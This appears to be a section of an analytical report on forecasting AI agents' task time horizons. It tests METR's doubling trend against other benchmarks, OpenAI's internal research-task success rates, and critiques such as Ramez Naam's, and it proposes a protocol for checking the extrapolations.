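Expectations of a sudden surge have been less accurate. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote in August 2025 that he had seen fairly compelling arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an 8-hour horizon by then. The newly released GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. He estimated that horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024, and concluded that progress was somewhat but not much faster than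 before. Less than six months later, Opus 4.6 passed 8 hours.

Cotra made one forecast of each kind. In January, her median forecast for the end of 2026 was a horizon of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. In March, she guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours on tasks like METR's, if METR could still measure it. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than 8 hours at least some of the time, including four reliably. She also argued that agents might handle very long projects by dividing them into shorter pieces, as teams of people do.

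Cotra's January median was 0.7 doublings below the 40 hours reported for GPT-6 Astra, and her March guess was at least 1.3 doublings above it. The March guess may therefore have been further off than the January forecast she retracted. But the 40 hours come from TH2 rather than from the tasks Cotra had in mind, and METR published the figure several weeks before the end of the year.

An informal poll of ten to twelve METR staff, taken before METR had measured Claude Opus 4.5, shows the same problem. On average, they gave a 68% chance that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026 and a 29% chance that it would pass 32. Claude Mythos Preview has probably passed 16 hours. The answer for 32 hours depends on whether hours measured on TH2 are equivalent to the hours the staff were forecasting.

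*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that extrapolations of METR's trend have already failed, because the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal research tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those extrapolations predicted. This is a fair test of using METR's trend to forecast work inside AI companies. It can't show that the trend failed on METR's own tasks, because the slower growth was measured on OpenAI's tasks, which are a different kind of work.

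### A test protocol

METR publishes its data, so outsiders could do much of the following test. They would need METR's tasks and a budget to rerun agents or time more people.

1. Freeze a common set of tasks. Old and new agents should attempt the same version of each task, with the same software and scoring rules. TH1 and TH1.1 have 102 unchanged tasks in common, and a future set could come from TH2, with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 run on it again. Then fit the line to the older agents and predict the newer ones. If the newer agents' horizons grow much more slowly on the frozen tasks than on the published chart, changes in the suite produced part of the trend, and extending it would be a mistake.

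2. Refit the trend using only tasks with measured lengths. If the doubling time for 2025 rises from the published 3.7 months to six or seven, the fast recent growth depends on experts' guesses. If it stays the same, the result supports the trend only up to about 8 hours, because TH1.1 has just five longer tasks with measured lengths. The reanalysis by ErnestScribbler doesn't answer this question, because it kept the estimated tasks.

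3. Leave out the longest tasks and predict the results on them. Fit each agent's success curve to tasks under 8 hours, then compare its predictions with the agent's results on longer ones. For example, an agent with a 12-hour horizon and a slope b of 0.6 should succeed on 35% of 24-hour tasks. This imitates what a forecaster does when extending the trend to tasks longer than any METR has used. Success rates that fall further below the predictions as tasks get longer would count strongly against a forecast about month-long work.

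4. Compare errors by task length for old and new agents. Group the tasks by length and subtract the predicted success rate from the actual one in each group, using tasks held out of the fit, as Fithian did. If agents improve evenly, their log-odds of success should rise by about the same amount in every group. OpenAI's estimates for its own research tasks come close to this. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours, which are gains of 1.05 and 1.28 in log-odds. Large gains on short tasks with little or no gain on the longest ones would count against extrapolation, because the fitted horizon could keep rising while agents made no progress on long work.

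5. Time people on a random sample of the tasks with estimated lengths. The sample has to be random because the tasks for which METR can most easily find people may also be the ones whose lengths experts guess best. The result would count against extrapolation if experts had overestimated the longest tasks by a larger factor than the shorter ones.

6. Register the prediction before METR measures the next agent. The registration should name the task suite, the starting date of the line, the rule for which agents count, the treatment of cheating, and the range of results that would contradict the forecast. For a frontier agent released on March 1, 2027, the two lines in the worked example predict 40 hours and 245 hours on the scale of TH1.1. They are 2.6 doublings apart, so even a measurement with a standard error of 0.7 doublings would usually show which was closer, provided that the suite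 has enough tasks of several hundred hours. Results outside the registered range count against the line in either direction. If one agent after another exceeds the prediction, as has happened with the older fits, the forecaster has underestimated the growth rate and shouldn't count those results as confirmation of the trend.

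## Whether other tasks show the same growth

METR chose the tasks behind its trend, so a trend line that correctly predicts METR's next measurement may still be wrong for other work. As with errors in the human times, it matters whether agents' horizons on other work differ in level or in growth rate. If those horizons are 50 times shorter than on METR's tasks but double just as fast, agents reach every milestone about 23 months later, assuming four months per doubling. If the horizons double more slowly, the delay keeps getting longer.

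### Horizons on other benchmarks

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks. METR relied on published scores and ran almost no new experiments. It used whatever information it could find to estimate how long each task takes people.

| Tasks | Source of the task lengths | Frontier horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
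| Math contest (Mock AIME) | A researcher's estimate, based on the three-hour time limit | 50 to over 200 minutes | about 3 months |
| Science questions, other math, competitive programming | Varies by benchmark | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2–6 months |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld, WebArena) | Recorded human attempts | 40–100 times shorter | similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | None; uses driving time between failures | not comparable | about 20 months |

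The time horizon for computer use is much shorter than the one for software, but it seems to grow at a similar rate. METR put computer use about two years behind the intellectual tasks, which corresponds to a 50-fold gap if horizons double every four months. Some of the gap may have little to do with task length, since OSWorld's developers attributed 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. If so, more accurate clicking would produce a one-time increase in the horizon.

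Self-driving is the clearest case of a different growth rate. With a doubling time of 20 months, the distance between failures grows 2.3-fold in two years, compared with 64-fold for a doubling time of four months. It was also METR's only example from real-world use. One company's cars are a narrow sample, but METR acknowledged that the other benchmarks can't show whether AI performance on real work lags by a constant factor or improves more slowly.

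Several of the doubling times are rough because many developers publish only one overall score per model. One score can't determine both the horizon and the slope b of the success curve, so METR assumed that b equals its own suite's average, 0.6. Suppose every task in a benchmark takes people 30 minutes, and a new model scores 80% where its predecessor scored 50%. The predecessor's horizon is 30 minutes. If b is 0.6, the new model's horizon is 149 minutes, an increase of 2.3 doublings. If b is 1.2, it is 67 minutes, or half as many doublings. METR saw this error on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, where assuming 0.6 made the trend too steep.

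For some tasks, a time horizon makes no sense. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly about videos under two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline puts its 50% horizon above 1,000 minutes, but METR suspects that questions about long videos don't take more steps to answer than questions about short ones. METR left out benchmarks where b was below 0.25 for most models.

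The benchmarks share two weaknesses with METR's suite. Many of the task lengths are guesses, and nearly all the tasks are easy to run and score, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning. METR adds that people may build benchmarks in areas where AI is about to improve, which would skew the sample toward fast trends. The two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and these benchmarks barely test the skills either needs. The similar growth rates therefore support extending METR's trend to other intellectual problems with checkable answers, but not much further.

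### Seventeen unusual machine-learning tasks

WeirdML, a benchmark of 17 unusual machine-learning problems, provides a more recent trend. In one problem, a model must write a program that recognizes which of five shapes is hidden in a cloud of 512 points. The models cannot use external tools. The benchmark's creator turned each problem into five tasks, which require accuracies of 25%, 50%, 70%, 90% and 95%, so one problem can produce both short and long tasks.

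No one timed people on WeirdML's tasks. Its creator asked four language models to estimate how long a median AI researcher would need to reach each accuracy without help from AI. Using these estimates, the 50% horizon rose from about 24 minutes for the June 2023 version of GPT-4 to about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every 4.8 months (95% interval 3.8 to 5.8). On METR's tasks, the horizon grew at nearly the same rate between GPT-4 and Opus 4.6, doubling every 4.6 months. WeirdML's horizons are longer, though, at seven times METR's for GPT-4 and three times METR's for Opus 4.6.

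This agreement is good evidence that METR's scaffold and its changes of tasks did not create the trend, because WeirdML's creator used neither. It is weaker evidence about the human times, because the four language models' estimates of them sometimes differed more than tenfold. For three tasks, the creator recorded personal estimates before seeing the models', and these were a third as long at 25% accuracy and an eighth as long at 95%. This error grows with task length, so it changes the estimated growth rate. Adjusting all the lengths to match the creator's estimates gives a doubling time of 5.7 months (interval 4.4 to 6.8). At that rate, the horizon grows 18-fold over two years instead of 32-fold.

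Three tasks are too few to settle which lengths are right, and another check counts against the adjustment. When the creator fitted GPT-5's results separately for low and high accuracies, the horizons were shorter at high accuracies, and the adjustment widened the gap. If human time tracked AI difficulty perfectly, the correct lengths should have closed it. The gap may exist because reaching 95% often takes a clever idea, while reaching 50% can take hours of routine coding that a model does easily.

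Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on WeirdML's second version. One explanation it suggests is that companies have not aimed their reinforcement learning at tasks without tools. But it had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a real acceleration. Still, a forecaster who extends METR's fast recent rate to other work assumes that the speed-up was general, and Epoch AI cautions that it may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to verify.

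### An index without human times

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids errors in human times because its calculation uses none. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, combine many benchmarks in one statistical framework, because any single benchmark can distinguish models only over a narrow range. Models of this type usually have the form

expected score of model m on benchmark j = 1 / (1 + e^(−s · (C − D)))

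Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model scored on both an easy and a hard benchmark links the two, just as an agent run on two of METR's suites would link those suites.

Steady growth in the index is evidence that the general rise in ability is not just a product of METR's choice of tasks. This evidence is only partly independent, because companies train on problems like those in the benchmarks. Errors in the benchmarks, such as those in FrontierMath, also distort the scores. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, Epoch AI estimates that the index has grown by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index has grown by 16.4 points a year since August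 2025.

Both figures are in index points, which don't measure length in hours, so neither is a doubling time. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, an essay on AI forecasts, the technology writer Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, the horizon would double every 4.3 months at 14 points a year and every 3.7 months at 16.4 points a year.

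But the five-point figure comes from models that METR had already measured, so the conversion reintroduces any errors in METR's task lengths. It also assumes that the next doubling will take as many points as the last. If doublings beyond 30 hours took seven points each, the time horizon would double every six months at the same 14 points a year. The index can therefore show that capability is still rising steadily, but not how soon agents will complete month-long tasks.

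A single company's index can also rise faster than the frontier's. Naam points out that much of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This matters for extrapolation because spending cannot keep accelerating indefinitely.

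### Research tasks inside OpenAI

All these benchmarks consist of tasks written to test AI. OpenAI has also published success rates for agents on work that its researchers wanted done. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These figures, published on 18 November 2026, depend on estimates of how long a person would need.

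These four percentages are enough to draw a rough success curve for each month if we treat each range as a single task length, its geometric midpoint (2.8 or 5.7 hours).

| Reading of OpenAI's figures | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5.0 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The growth rate is close to METR's at 50% success but almost four times slower at 80%, even though both rows come from the same data. The log-odds of success rose more on the longer tasks, so the curve became flatter, with b falling from 0.69 to 0.46. The flattening cancels most of the gain at 80%.

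If b were the same in both months, the two horizons would instead grow at the same rate, doubling about every three and a half months. Two points per curve are too few to show whether the flattening is real. The 80% values are also far below two hours, so results on shorter tasks would give better estimates of them.

Horizons are clearly much shorter on OpenAI's tasks than on METR's. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of a working week is 18 times the 2.2 hours in the table. OpenAI's researchers know their projects, while METR times newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers in METR's comparison. This difference in familiarity could explain much of the gap.

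OpenAI's average also combines kinds of work with very different success rates, from monitoring training runs (79%) to writing code for the systems that serve finished models (25%). For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports rates between August and October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. These are again differences in level, and without the same breakdown for March, they don't show which kinds of work improved fastest.

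A change in the mix of tasks could look like progress. Suppose researchers test agents only on monitoring work and serving code, where their success rates stay fixed at 79% and 25% respectively. If the share of monitoring tasks rises from 20% to 40%, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 47% even though the agents have not improved.

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the increase may come from changes in what researchers delegate. The mix of tasks could easily have changed, because agents did 11 times as much work per researcher in October as in May. But in the simplified example, monitoring would have to grow from 0% to 39% of the work to raise success from 25% to 46%. A shift that large seems unlikely, so the agents probably did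 improve.

Changes in the mix of tasks can also hide progress. Researchers who see an agent succeed tend to give it a harder task next time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's staff were already assigning more complex and longer-running tasks between January and August. If tasks within the two-to-four-hour range became harder over the year, the measured growth is slower than the actual growth.

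OpenAI could separate the two effects by running its October agents on a sample of the March assignments, with each project restored to its state at the time. Its researchers could score the March and October results without knowing which agent produced them, and time themselves doing some of the same assignments.

### Whether real work is falling further behind

Naam uses OpenAI's figures and a similar chart from Google to argue that benchmark trends badly overstate what AI can do in real research. He puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations that convert ECI scores to METR's horizons give values 33 and 41 times as long. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, is off by a factor of more than 100. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew slowly from June to October.

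A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months each. If the growth rates were equal, OpenAI's 80% horizon would grow from 16 minutes to an eight-hour day in about 20 months. With a six-month doubling time it would take 29 months, and with the 19-month doubling time in the table above, nearly eight years. Naam's claim about growth therefore matters much more for a forecast than his multiples.

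The multiples themselves depend on what he compares. Multiplying 16 minutes by 33 gives almost nine hours, which is a converted index score and not a horizon that METR measured. The highest measured 80% horizon on the METR chart he shows is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. (A newer model would presumably have a longer one.)

*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long for tasks of random difficulty. If this disputed claim is right, more than three of the five doublings in Naam's gap would come from METR's method of calculation rather than from a difference between benchmarks and real work. The error would be a constant factor, however, so it would not explain a widening gap.

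Real assignments are sometimes ambiguous or impossible, and an agent's tools can fail. These problems lower an 80% horizon far more than a 50% one. Naam raises OpenAI's figure to allow for them and says the remaining uncertainty hardly affects his conclusions. That is plausible for the length of the horizon, since a modest correction wouldn't remove a 33-fold gap. But the growth rate could be skewed if the share of bad assignments changed as researchers began handing over more work, and a single adjustment for the whole period can't show whether it did.

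Slow growth is also hard to detect over four months. If horizons double every four months, they should double once between June and October. But if the June and October estimates each have an error of half a doubling, the measured change would usually fall anywhere between a drop of a quarter and a fivefold rise. Google published figures for only one period, so its data can't be used to measure growth.

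At 50% success, OpenAI's figures somewhat support a milder version of the claim. If METR's horizon doubled every 3.6 months, as reported for its new suite, it would have grown 3.8-fold between March and October, while the horizon on OpenAI's tasks grew 2.6-fold. The gap would have widened by a factor of about 1.5 in seven months, but a moderate change in the task mix or errors in the estimated hours could account for a difference that small.

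Naam is right that a horizon on METR's chart does not translate into the same number of hours of work in an AI company, but he has not established that growth is much slower on real research. The failure of *AI 2027*'s early numbers counts against that scenario, which assumed faster growth than METR had measured.

### Work that is hard to score

Many of OpenAI's research tasks still have a quick test of success, such as whether a training run starts. Choosing a research direction has no such test, so it is harder for companies to use reinforcement learning on that kind of work. If agents improve mainly where they get clear feedback, the growth rate on METR's tasks won't apply to work that depends on judgement.

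Kinniment and colleagues included tests of judgement in METR's November 2026 update. In one test, AI models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America, summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. In another test, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Designing an evaluation is close to METR's daily work, so its staff can judge the results well, although their standards may be stricter than other people's.

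These results show that agents are less capable on such tasks, but not that their ability has stopped growing. METR rates Claude Opus 5.5 and other new models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, and the models of a year earlier "clearly below the bar". A design can evidently pass the bar without being useful to METR. More importantly, the ratings don't measure how much the models improved. The change could correspond to one doubling of a time horizon or to five, so a forecaster can't compare it with the trend on software tasks. Matt Putz, one of the update's authors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

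METR could express the results of its evaluation-design test in hours of human work by having people spend 2, 8 and 40 hours on designs and having raters score these blind, mixed with the AI models' designs. If raters judged one model's designs as good as people's two-hour designs, and those of a model released a year later as good as the eight-hour ones, the human-equivalent time would have doubled every six months. That growth rate could be compared with the 50% horizon's, although this measure compares the quality of the work instead of counting successes. The raters would have to apply the same standard in both years, which they could check by rescoring some of the older designs.
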